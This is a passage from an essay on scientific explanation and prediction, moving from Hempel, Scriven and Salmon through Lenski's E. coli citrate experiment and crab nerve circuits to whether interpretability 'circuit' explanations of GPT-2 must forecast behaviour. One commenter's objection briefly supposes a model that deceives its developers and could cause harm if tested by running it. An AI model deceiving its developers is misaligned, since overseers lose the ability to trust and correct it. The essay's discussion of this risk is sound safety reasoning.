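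The doctor's only evidence for the sensitivity is the cancer. Hempel called explanations of this kind self-evidencing and argued that they are not circular, because a person who asks why something happened already accepts that it did. Astronomers likewise explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, even if the lines are their only evidence for those elements.

Hempel used the same idea to answer another of Scriven's examples, in which a bridge collapses. Investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that fatigue was the cause. They know that the fatigue was severe enough to bring down the bridge only because the bridge fell. Hempel replied that the symmetry thesis requires only that the explanation would have allowed a prediction if people had known all of it beforehand, whether or not they could have.

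Hempel gave a similar reply about evolution. He separated the story of evolution, in which dinosaurs appeared and later died out, from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story only describes the extinction, and the theory can explain it only with many further assumptions about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. If those assumptions are specific enough to make the extinction at least probable, someone who had known them beforehand could have predicted it. Without assumptions that specific, biologists have explained less about the extinction than they think.

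### Does completeness ask too much?

Hempel did not expect scientists to write out every law and condition. He thought that saying butter melted because someone put it in a hot pan was as harmless as skipping steps in a mathematical proof. A complete explanation also doesn't have to cover every detail of an event. If someone knocks over an open bottle of ink, simple laws about fluids may explain why the ink ran out. They don't explain the exact shape of the stain, but nobody who gives this explanation claims that they do.

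Hempel contrasted this with Sigmund Freud's explanation of his own slip in writing "October 20th" in a notebook in September. Freud had few patients at the time, and one was due on that date in October, so he attributed the slip to a wish that the day would come sooner. Hempel pointed out that even if slips of the pen always express wishes, that implies only that Freud would make some slip expressing this wish, not this particular one. The explanation is partial because it covers a wider class of events than the one Freud set out to explain.

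Some sciences provide what Hempel asked for. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989) lists textbook derivations that come very close to Hempel's model, including those of the angle at which a projectile travels farthest and the proportions of traits in crossbred peas. All of these derivations explain general patterns. Complete explanations of single events are harder to find outside fields such as astronomy, where the laws of motion imply the date of an eclipse. Even there, as Hempel acknowledged, the derivation needs the premise that nothing, such as an unexpected comet, will interfere before the event.

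That premise is nearly always safe in astronomy, but it is usually the whole difficulty in biology, where floods, droughts and new predators decide which organisms survive. Some sciences can therefore meet Hempel's standard, but medicine and evolutionary biology can't meet it for most of the individual events they are said to explain.

Allowing explanations to cite dispositions such as sensitivity to radiation makes the standard too easy to meet. Whenever an outcome follows a condition only sometimes, someone can say afterwards that the affected individual was sensitive. "Sensitive people develop the disease" is then close to a definition. Hempel answered that researchers might one day find a separate test for sensitivity. Until they do, adding sensitivity to the explanation allows no new predictions.

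A more promising defense, which Kitcher traces to Hempel and the philosopher Peter Railton, distinguishes what people say when they explain an event from the ideal explanation of it. A doctor who mentions syphilis gives true information about the ideal explanation of a patient's paresis without knowing the rest of it. This accounts for the feeling that the doctor has explained something. But the symmetry thesis then applies only to the ideal explanation, which perhaps nobody has. It does not guarantee that someone who can explain an event in the ordinary sense could have predicted it.

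### Events that really are improbable

All these replies assume that there is something more to find out. Hempel accepted that in parts of physics there may not be, because the basic laws of quantum theory give only probabilities. He therefore added a second model, for statistical explanations. Its simplest form is

P(G | F) = r
b is F
therefore, with probability r, b is G

Salmon illustrates it with Hempel's example of a patient, John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Here F is having the infection and taking the drug, G is quick recovery, and r must be close to 1. If doctors then learn that Jones had a strain that resists penicillin, the probability of quick recovery drops to nearly zero and the explanation fails, although everything in it is still true. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to take into account any such relevant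 fact known at the time.

Hempel refused to call statistical explanations incomplete, since they may be the best anyone could ever give. But his account then can't explain improbable events. Suppose an atom has a 1% chance of decaying today, and no hidden difference separates the atoms that decay from those that don't. On his account, the decay law explains the atom's survival, because it makes survival 99% probable, but it doesn't explain the atom's decay, although a physicist understands both outcomes equally well. Hempel can't reply that the explanation of the decay is incomplete, because there is nothing to add. Kitcher credits Richard Jeffrey and Salmon with pressing this kind of objection.

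Salmon argues that the paresis and evolution examples count only against the broad claim that all explanations, including statistical ones, could have served as predictions. He finds the paresis case "quite telling" against that claim. The claim can't fail for deductive explanations, because there it means only that the conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises.

### Causes that leave an event unlikely

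A high probability is not enough for a statistical explanation either. In Salmon's best-known example, another John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills for a year and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, so the outcome was certain, but the pills made no difference to it.

In Salmon's view, a factor's relevance to an explanation depends on whether it changes the event's probability. Jones's probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills. The probability of paresis is about 0.25 with untreated syphilis and zero without it, so the infection makes a large difference even though paresis remains unlikely.

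Salmon later argued that explaining an event means showing how its causes produced it. A cause can produce an effect that it made only slightly more probable, so an explanation may cite a factor that leaves the event improbable. The account also rules out explaining a storm by a barometer reading, or a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, because the reading doesn't cause the storm and the shadow doesn't cause the height.

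Hempel's sweepstakes ticket is still awkward for this view, because buying a ticket also raises the chance of winning from zero to something small. A proposal by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which Kitcher describes, helps by treating every why-question as a comparison, so that "Why did this happen?" is short for "Why did this happen rather than that?" Buying a ticket explains why one person won rather than a neighbor who never bought one, but not why that person won rather than the other ticket holders.

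The paresis example also involves two comparisons. Untreated syphilis explains why one patient has paresis and a healthy brother doesn't, but not why this patient developed it and another with untreated syphilis didn't. Scriven had the first comparison in mind and Hempel the second. Doctors can explain the first difference well without being able to explain the second, but they need to explain the second to predict which infected patients will develop paresis.

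### What explanations are for

By the late 1960s most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), argues that they went too far and stopped asking how explanation and prediction are related. Hempel and Oppenheim had written in a 1948 article that scientific explanation is important because of its potential to predict. Hempel cut the paragraph containing that claim when he reprinted the article in 1965.

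If explanations don't have to predict, it is less clear why anyone should want them. Salmon argued in 1978 that even a being who could predict everything would lack knowledge of "the mechanisms of production and propagation of structure in the world". He later conceded that such a being would have no occasion to ask why. The feeling of understanding is also a poor reason to value explanations. Douglas cites J. D. Trout, who argues that this feeling can come from overconfidence and hindsight, as when people find an outcome obvious once they know it.

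Douglas answers that people, with their limited minds, need explanations to think their way to new predictions, which then test the explanations. The symmetry thesis was too strict because it required an explanation to predict the event it explained. Douglas requires only that an explanation lead to further predictions, whether by strict deduction or by working out what a cause or mechanism would do in a slightly different setting. For example, someone who thinks low pressure causes rain will predict rain wherever the pressure is low. Some of those predictions will fail, and the failures will show that temperature and moisture matter too.

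One of Hempel's own examples fits this description well. The physicist Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes water up a pump, which would explain why pumps can't raise water more than about 34 feet. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury just under two and a half feet high. Torricelli confirmed this by experiment. The column should also be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air above it, and Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a barometer up a mountain. The support for Torricelli's explanation came from these two predictions rather than from the pumps it was proposed to explain.

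Douglas's standard rules out stories such as Rudyard Kipling's account of how the elephant got its trunk, which lead to no predictions or to ones that quickly fail. But it can't replace Salmon's standard, because a barometer also produces many successful predictions. Douglas uses her standard to decide which explanations are scientific, and deciding what counts as an explanation still requires something like causation. The standard also doesn't specify how many predictions an explanation must yield, or how different they must be from what people already knew.

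Doctors can test the syphilis explanation of paresis even though they cannot predict which untreated patients will develop it. If untreated syphilis is the only cause of paresis, then patients with paresis should turn out to have had syphilis, and treating syphilis early should prevent paresis.

Douglas thinks evolutionary theory passes too. It implies which kinds of fossils should turn up in rocks of a given age, how similar the genes of different species should be, and that human fossils will not lie beside those of *Tyrannosaurus*. Some of these predictions concern the distant past, but Douglas counts a claim as a prediction if the person making it doesn't yet know whether it is true. None of them is about which species will survive, the kind of prediction Scriven said biologists couldn't make.

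Leconte defends a looser standard, on which a theory predicts any fact that nobody used to construct it, even one that everyone already knew. By this standard, Darwin's theory of sexual selection predicts features like the peacock's tail, because the theory alone implies that traits that help only in mating can spread. The looser standard is easier for a theory to meet but harder to check, because we often have to guess whether someone had a fact in mind while building the theory. Recording a prediction before the result removes that doubt.

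Leconte illustrates the difference mainly with an argument by the biologists Virginie Orgogozo and David Stern that evolution tends to reuse genes that gather many signals and switch a whole developmental process on or off. One such gene controls where bristles grow on a fruit fly. Leconte counts its repeated role in evolution as a successful prediction, because Orgogozo and Stern could infer it from how flies develop. They called it a post hoc explanation, though they also predicted that genes of this kind would be important for other traits. Forecasts in the strict sense are easier to test in the laboratory, where biologists can start many populations from the same ancestor and see how often evolution repeats itself.

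## Two biological cases: evolving bacteria and crab nerve circuits

The biologist Richard Lenski began such an experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all grown from a single clone. Each population lives in a flask with a little glucose, which it uses up within a day. Researchers then move a hundredth of the population to fresh medium, where it grows back in about 6.6 generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

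The medium also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so a population that evolved this ability would gain a large supply of food. One of the twelve populations evolved it after about 31,500 generations, or 15 years. By generation 33,000, its citrate users had become efficient, and the population grew to several times its former size. None of the other eleven populations has evolved the ability, according to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025).

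### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the delay. The trait may have required only one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it may also have required earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. Biologists call the second kind of outcome historically contingent because it depends on earlier events that could have gone differently.

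The two explanations imply different results if evolution restarts from the frozen samples. If one rare mutation was enough, bacteria from every period should be equally likely to evolve the trait. If earlier mutations were needed, bacteria from later periods should be more likely to evolve it.

The researchers revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from clones from the first 15,000 generations. Only 13 of the 270 clones they tested produced citrate users, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later.

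The population's history had evidently made the trait easier to evolve, but it still evolved rarely. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three lineages, one of which later produced the citrate users in the main experiment. In the replays, 8 of 37 clones from that lineage evolved the trait, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. Someone who had these figures in advance could have picked the lineage most likely to evolve the trait, but could not have predicted when it would.

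### The mutation and what it depended on

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) identified the mutation by sequencing 29 clones. The *E. coli* gene *citT* encodes a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. The mutation duplicated a short stretch of DNA, placing a copy of *citT* after a different promoter, a sequence that switches on the gene that follows it. This promoter works when oxygen is present. The researchers found the duplication in all 33 citrate-using clones they screened from generations 33,000 to 40,000, and in none of 27 other clones.

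They then recreated the mutation in a clone from the right lineage that could not yet use citrate. The clone began to grow on citrate, but only more than 60 hours after the glucose had run out. In the main experiment the next transfer comes within a day, so the first citrate users must have gained very little. The altered clone still had an advantage of about 1% over its parent.

Citrate use became efficient when the bacteria acquired more copies of the rearranged gene. The researchers reproduced this step too by adding many copies at once on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Bacteria from the lineage that had evolved citrate use then grew about as well as the citrate users of generation 33,000. But the same plasmid gave only slow, erratic growth in the ancestor and the other two lineages, so the mutation's effect depended on what else had changed in the genome.

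The 2012 study did not establish which earlier changes mattered. Blount and colleagues suspected a mutation in the gene *arcB*, but repeatedly failed to move it between strains to test this. The preparatory mutations have no known effect to screen for, so there was no simple way to tell whether a clone was ready to evolve citrate use.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) worked out more of the history in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, and Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) summarize it in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the ancestor, but early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with much more beneficial mutations for growing on glucose. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product of glucose, made it slightly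 beneficial again. By then large improvements had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

Scriven had this kind of explanation in mind. We can understand each step afterwards, but predicting the result in 1988 would have required foreseeing a particular series of random mutations in one of twelve identical flasks.

### Faster evolution under direct selection

Eight years after the replay experiments, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long delay was an artifact of Lenski's conditions. They expected bacteria to evolve citrate use quickly, through the same kind of mutation, if citrate users had a larger advantage. In some flasks they made citrate the only food. In others they added a little glucose or glycerol but transferred the bacteria weekly instead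 of daily, so that for several days in each cycle only citrate users could grow.

They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the earliest after about 12 generations. With weekly transfers and as much citrate as in Lenski's medium, 15 of 16 flasks of the common laboratory strain K-12 produced citrate users within nine weeks, as did 6 of 12 flasks of Lenski's starting strain.

*Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016) suggests why daily transfers would slow this down. Extra copies of a gene are common. In *Salmonella*, a related bacterium, between one cell in 1,000 and one in 10,000 typically carries a duplicate of any given region. But cells easily lose these copies, and carrying them can slow growth. Bacteria with extra copies of *citT* may gain a little after the glucose runs out each day, then fall behind when researchers move them to fresh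 glucose. If so, preparatory mutations may not be needed to explain the delay.

Blount and Lenski replied in an essay, which the biology blog Sandwalk quotes at length in *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016), whose title refers to Minnich. They point out that their own replays had sometimes produced citrate users within weeks, when they placed bacteria with the right history on plates of citrate. In their view, finding conditions that speed up the change doesn't make it any less rare in the original experiment.

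Each side has evidence that the other's explanation doesn't cover. Daily transfers may explain why the trait was rare in all twelve populations, but not why later clones from one population evolved it more often than earlier clones in the replays. But Lenski's starting strain evolved it in six of Van Hofwegen and colleagues' flasks without thousands of generations of preparation. Five of the six contained glycerol, so there is less evidence that this happens readily with glucose, the sugar in Lenski's medium. How likely the change is probably depends on both the conditions and the bacteria's history.

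### Why nobody could have named the flask or the date

Van Hofwegen and colleagues also argue that the timing was predictable. They estimate that about one cell in 10¹⁴ would have both the *citT* mutation and a second mutation needed for efficient growth, and that Lenski had to screen close to 10¹⁴ cells. They made this calculation after the result was known, but even an accurate rate known in 1988 would have given only a vague forecast.

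If citrate use arose at a constant rate, on average once every 31,500 generations across the twelve populations combined, the first case would have a 10% chance of appearing before generation 3,300 and a 10% chance of appearing after generation 72,500. Each population would have a one-in-twelve chance of being first.

The real rate varied with the mutations each population had already accumulated. Two things made the later mutation hard to forecast, even for someone who knew how *citT* works. Mutations happen at random, so identical populations acquire different ones, and nobody could recognize beforehand how the early mutations changed the probability of the later one.

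### What biologists can forecast about evolution

Knowing how *citT* works did support a different prediction. If bacteria need this gene to take in citrate, a strain without it should not evolve citrate use, however strong the selection. Van Hofwegen and colleagues tested such a strain, and it never evolved citrate use, while ordinary K-12 did in most flasks. The citrate-using mutants they sequenced had acquired extra copies of *citT*, a new promoter for it, or both.

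The researchers had also expected that a strain without *rpoS*, a gene that helps bacteria cope with stress, would not evolve citrate use, because they assumed starving cells need the gene to generate useful mutations. Instead, the strain evolved citrate use repeatedly. The known mechanism correctly identified one gene that the trait requires, but the researchers had to run the experiment to learn that the trait does not require *rpoS*.

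The mechanism also predicts the kind of mutation better than the exact mutation. All 19 citrate users that Blount and colleagues examined from the replays had mutations affecting *citT*. Eight had duplications like the original, but no two began and ended at the same places. In six others, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted itself near the gene and probably supplied the promoter.

All twelve main populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, and many of the same genes mutated repeatedly, though rarely at the same letter of DNA. The 2018 review by Blount and colleagues also describes an experiment by Travisano and colleagues, who took a clone from each population after 2,000 generations and used it to start three new populations on maltose, another sugar. At first, the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose. After 1,000 generations, the 36 new populations had become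 much more alike, so one could have roughly predicted their final fitness without knowing most of their history.

The review of 51 laboratory studies finds that overall fitness tends to be more repeatable than the traits and mutations behind it, and that outcomes become less repeatable the longer populations have evolved apart. Biologists can therefore often forecast how most populations will respond to a given kind of selection. A rare event in a single population, such as the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment, is much harder to forecast.

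### One crab rhythm from many different circuits

The crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of nerve cells that controls the stomach muscles, presents a difficulty that does not involve chance mutations. Researchers have mapped how these cells connect. One of the rhythms the cells produce, the pyloric rhythm, comes from three types of neuron that fire in bursts in a fixed order. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes a standard model of the circuit with three cells and seven inhibitory connections, through which activity in one cell suppresses activity in another.

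The wiring diagram doesn't show how strong the connections are, or how easily current flows through the various channels in each cell's membrane. The version of the model in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* has 31 of these quantities, called conductances. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported that models of this circuit with very different conductances can produce nearly the same rhythm.

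Other models give similar results. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a collection of simplified circuits selected for having similar timing to the real rhythm. Seven of their 15 parameters still varied over more than 94% of the allowed range. For real crabs, Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the quantities that matter to the circuit, and infers that each animal produces a good enough rhythm in its own way.

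*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that this is possible because a circuit has many more parameters than its rhythm has features. Changes in some parameters can therefore offset changes in others. Here a single wiring diagram fits many circuits that really differ, whereas Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that fit a single XOR network.

### Crabs that differ only under stress

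These crabs experience temperature shifts of up to 10 °C in a day, so their circuits have to work over a wide range. *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* reports recordings of the rhythm between 7 and 23 °C. The researchers measured each neuron's phase, which is the delay before its burst starts or ends, divided by the length of the cycle. A neuron that starts firing 0.4 seconds into a one-second cycle has a phase of 0.4, as does one that starts 0.2 seconds into a half-second cycle.

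Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015) report in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* that warming speeds up the rhythm over a broad range of temperatures but leaves the phases almost unchanged. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". Marder reports that all the animals cope well with large changes, and that crashes under extreme conditions reveal the differences between them.

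Such differences can stay hidden. Suppose, for example, that the rhythm depends only on one conductance minus another, and that it fails if this difference falls below 1. One crab has conductances of 5 and 3, and another has 10 and 8, so the difference is 2 in both. If warming raises the first conductance by 10% and the second by 30%, the differences become 1.6 and 0.6. The first crab's rhythm continues and the second's fails, even though the two rhythms were identical in cool water.

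Acidity has similar effects. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) exposed the stomatogastric ganglion and the ganglion that drives the heart to pH values from 5.5 to 10.4. Both ganglia generally kept their rhythms between pH 6.1 and 8.8, which surprised the researchers because the channels are sensitive to pH in this range. Animals differed greatly in their sensitivity.

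The two ganglia also differed from each other, which the researchers had not expected. The heart rhythm withstood acid better than the stomach rhythm did, but was less tolerant of alkaline conditions. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports that the heart rhythm was also more stable than the stomach rhythm at high temperatures in living crabs. A circuit's tolerance of one kind of stress is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle another.

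Researchers infer that the animals differ because their conductances differ, and Haley and colleagues say this is probably the reason. If so, the wiring diagram and the normal rhythm aren't enough to predict when a particular crab's rhythm will crash. They do support the general prediction that crabs' rhythms will keep their phases across the temperatures the animals usually encounter.

Better measurements could help predict how an individual crab's circuit will behave, though they could not have helped anyone foresee the random mutations in Lenski's flasks. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a circuit of this kind and recording how the phases shift can reveal the strength of its connections. Marder and colleagues also discuss evidence that a crab's environment may alter the temperature at which the rhythm crashes, so a forecaster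 might need to know where the crab has been living.

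## Whether the defence from evolution covers neural network circuits

Circuit researchers could defend their explanations the way Scriven defended evolutionary theory. If a biologist can explain why some birds survived a flood that nobody foresaw, perhaps a researcher can explain how GPT-2 small completes names without being able to predict its next answer. Researchers in the field already often compare it to biology. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), an essay on what looking inside AI systems can achieve, quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who says machine learning has the elegance of biology rather than physics because a simple training procedure produces intricate structure, much as evolution does.

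That resemblance isn't enough for the defense to work. Networks would also have to be hard to forecast for the same reasons as organisms.

### Chance, history and unmeasured conditions

Mutations in Lenski's flasks were random, so identical populations changed in different ways. A trained network, by contrast, gives the same logits every time it runs on the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot may pick its next word at random, but the text determines the probabilities it picks from.

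Biologists have also lost most of the history they want to explain. A network's history matters too, and can leave hidden traces. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-bracket shortcut in some of their bracket networks is left over from early training, because similar networks relied on it before settling on the counting rule. But any remnant of the shortcut is in the finished network's parameters, and the researchers could examine copies saved during training. Lenski's frozen samples also preserve earlier stages, but revived bacteria acquire new mutations.

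The third obstacle in biology is that some relevant conditions go unmeasured. Doctors don't know what makes some syphilis patients develop paresis, and the wiring diagram of a crab's stomach circuit omits the conductances that determine when its rhythm crashes. By contrast, all of GPT-2 small's parameters are stored in a file. A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* who has worked in neuroscience lists further advantages of studying networks, such as reading every internal value at once and experimenting on identical copies. A network researcher can change one value and see every effect, while a neuroscientist may train mice for months and then record from a tiny fraction of their neurons.

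The defence from evolution is considerably weaker for neural network circuits. Hempel required only that people could have predicted the event from the explanation if they had known everything in it beforehand. Nobody knew about the flood beforehand, but whoever tests GPT-2 small chooses the input sentence and so knows it in advance. The three-step description omits how strongly the heads respond to conflicting signals, but the parameters already determined this before the test.

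Once people use an AI system, it does face unpredictable outside events, like the flood. Nobody can list what users will type next year or which websites an AI agent will visit. This makes it hard to forecast when a system will fail in use, but it doesn't make it harder to predict what the system will output on a given text.

### Complexity and the cheapest forecast

A biologist's remaining reason for not forecasting is complexity, which also applies to neural networks. *The limited upside of interpretability* bases its argument on computational irreducibility, an idea it takes from the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its later state is to let it go through every step. The Earth's orbit is different, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without simulating every moment in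 between.

This argument doesn't depend on chance. A system can be irreducible even if its rules are simple and its starting point is known exactly, so the argument still applies when we have access to all of a network's parameters. Beckage and colleagues add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behavior in hindsight, though this may not help them predict it. This is close to Scriven's position, except that it doesn't rely on random mutations. The essay concludes that the most efficient way to predict what a complex AI system will do in some environment is to run it in exactly that environment.

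Running GPT-2 small is an easy way to find out how it completes a single sentence, since it takes a fraction of a second. For a whole class of inputs, running the network can take more computation than any other method. Gross and colleagues' compact proofs avoided nearly all of that computation, so at least some networks allow shortcuts. The essay argues that large networks plausibly resemble ecosystems and brains, but it doesn't prove that these networks lack shortcuts.

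Commenters raised two further objections. One is that the irreducibility argument treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Simplified models forecast poorly in ecology and well in chemistry, and nobody yet knows which field neural networks will resemble more. The other is that running a system is a bad way to learn about it when its behavior could be dangerous. If a model might be deceiving its developers, they can't safely find out by giving it an opportunity to cause harm.

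Coarse descriptions can also support forecasts that detailed ones can't. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, without running it. But a commenter points out that someone who knew roughly how it searches through possible moves and judges the resulting positions could predict that it will win. The essay accepts that coarse models can forecast reliably, but says the forecasts will probably be limited in scope, usually giving the direction of a change and not its size. For example, a model of elections might imply that turnout rises in a national crisis, but not by how much.

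The name circuit's best prediction was of this type, since it gave the direction of the change when both names repeat but not the size. Complexity is a reasonable excuse for not predicting the size, but a weaker one for a description that, taken literally, implies that the network has no preference in sentences it mostly completes correctly.

### What a circuit paper claims

How much a circuit explanation has to predict depends on whether researchers claim it explains why the model gave a particular answer, how the model can do a task, or how the model behaves in general. Wang and colleagues mainly set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the name task, but they also hoped that understanding the mechanism would help predict behavior on new kinds of input.

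An explanation can cover a single answer, such as GPT-2 small's wrong answer, "Courtney", when Courtney gives Sara a bone. Someone who attributes this answer to the bone's effect on the S-inhibition heads has to predict what happens to it if the object's influence changes and everything else stays the same. They don't have to predict the answer for other pairs of names or say which other objects cause errors. The researchers who proposed the explanation tested the effect of changing the object's influence by substituting information from the word "snack", which corrected most of the errors in their enlarged circuit.

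An explanation of a single answer is the claim most like Scriven's, since it concerns one event after it has happened. It therefore needs no general forecasting power. But the comparison with evolution is limited, because a researcher can rerun the network on the sentence with one thing changed, while a biologist can't repeat the flood with the same birds nesting somewhere else. The explanation should correctly predict what the network does then.

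A claim about ability is broader. The claim that GPT-2 small can name the recipient because its heads carry out the three steps implies predictions about interventions on those heads and about new sentences that call for the same steps. Such predictions have had mixed results. Disabling the name movers reduced performance much less than expected, but adjusting the inhibition heads of GPT-2 medium improved its answers about colored objects, as Merullo and colleagues had predicted.

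An explanation of an ability doesn't have to predict every failure. An account of how the heart pumps blood can be correct and useful without predicting who will have a heart attack. Circuit researchers can say the same about errors that their account of the name circuit doesn't predict, but not about sentences that repeat both names, because GPT-2 small mostly completes those correctly and the three steps don't explain how. So the claim has to be limited to sentences that repeat only one name. That limit is reasonable if researchers state it beforehand, but if they add such limits after each failure, no result could count against their explanation.

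The claim about general behavior would be that GPT-2 small outputs whichever name occurs only once. It implies an answer for every sentence of that kind, including those the network gets wrong. Its predictions should also be better than those of someone who has never seen the circuit. On ordinary sentences the three steps fail this test, because they imply the same answers that such a person would guess.

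The defence from evolution doesn't excuse a general claim about network behavior that fails on new cases. Scriven's argument was only about explaining particular outcomes. Biologists who make general claims about evolution, such as that fitness is more repeatable than the mutations behind it, check them against many populations.

### How much forecasting should count

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat forecasting as one merit among several. Their explanatory virtues framework draws on four accounts of good explanation: the Bayesian account, Thomas Kuhn's, David Deutsch's, and Hempel's account based on laws. A valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a chain of causes and be testable. Researchers then choose between valid explanations by their virtues, the most important of which are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

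Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they made it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score

log P(data | explanation) − k(explanation)

where k measures the explanation's complexity, for instance in bits. Suppose someone adds the exception "unless the object is the keys" to the three steps, at a cost of 30 bits. If the exception makes the observed answers 2⁵⁰ times as probable, the score rises by 20 (using logarithms to base 2), so the original description was easy to improve. If it makes them only 2¹⁰ times as probable, the score falls by 20 and the exception isn't worth having. The formula counts only data that researchers already have, so a change could raise the score and still fail on new sentences. That is why fruitfulness has to be a separate requirement.

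Under the framework, running the network is also no substitute for explaining it. A full record of every calculation the network performs on an input is valid and perfectly accurate, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good explanation because it compresses nothing and predicts nothing about other inputs.

They give circuit analysis the lowest of three grades for fruitfulness, and also mark it down for having few general principles about which circuits a network is likely to contain. They think the field should outgrow its resemblance to biology. They worry that interpretability researchers who catalog a model's features are like a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how any of them evolved. They argue that sciences with general laws to test have tended to advance faster.

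The framework doesn't say how to weigh one virtue against another. The three steps are simpler than the enlarged name circuit, for example, but the enlarged circuit reproduces more of the network's errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different purposes may weigh the virtues differently, so two researchers could use the framework and still disagree about which account is better. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a good explanation is hard to achieve without fruitfulness, which counts against a circuit that predicts nothing new.

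Li and colleagues, who are instrumentalists, go further and treat forecasting as sufficient. They want AI models to come with something like an engineer's tolerances, which specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail.

They also doubt that interventions are as trustworthy as many researchers assume. Their example is CRISPR gene editing, which can activate a protein that suppresses tumors. Cells in which this response is defective do better after the editing, so experimenters can unknowingly select for them and draw false conclusions about cancer. Ablation can also disturb a network in unintended ways, as the hidden second "Mary" showed.

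Correlation alone can mislead when conditions change. A barometer's readings stop being informative about the weather if someone carries it up a mountain, and only a person who knows what it responds to would expect that. Li and colleagues could establish their correlations only because they had trained hundreds of similar networks. A company with one large model has no such population, so it needs some other reason to trust an internal sign on untried inputs, and the most obvious one is knowing what causes what. An instrumentalist can accept this and still value causal knowledge only for the forecasts it allows. The disagreement would then be about cases like the bone, where a causal explanation of past errors hasn't yet helped anyone forecast new ones.

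### Short explanations and rare cases

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the search for mechanisms inside neural networks is mostly a mistake. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, far more than the paragraph or so of explanation that a person can hold in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation must therefore leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases.

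The name circuit supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on this point, since the three steps leave out details, such as the object, that contribute to errors. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying the components the model used for one task, but those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

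They recommend studying AI from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. This means looking at patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect or change traits such as honesty. But a summary at that level can also leave out rare cases. The tools that failed to improve forecasts in CHIVE described a model's activity without tracing any circuits, so avoiding circuits doesn't solve the problem.

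The comparison between terabytes and a paragraph is most convincing as an argument against explaining a whole model at once. A single behavior can have a short explanation even in a large model, and that explanation can lead researchers to rare cases. Gurnee and colleagues studied what the counting heads attend to and found that "@@" disrupts line breaking. Their explanation left this case out at first, but they used the explanation to decide where to look.

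Newer evidence also weakens one of the essay's supporting points, that neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a review of the work and the reactions to it, calls the work an important advance but not a sign that interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each component's function makes a circuit easier to describe, but it isn't enough to determine which name the model will output when several components push the output in different directions.

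### The turn to practical usefulness

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the clock algorithm, and Arthur Conmy, who helped discover the name circuit, now work at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they and their team report giving up the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. They suggest that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but little on the rules of thumb. That would explain why the name circuit accounts for typical answers but misses the errors.

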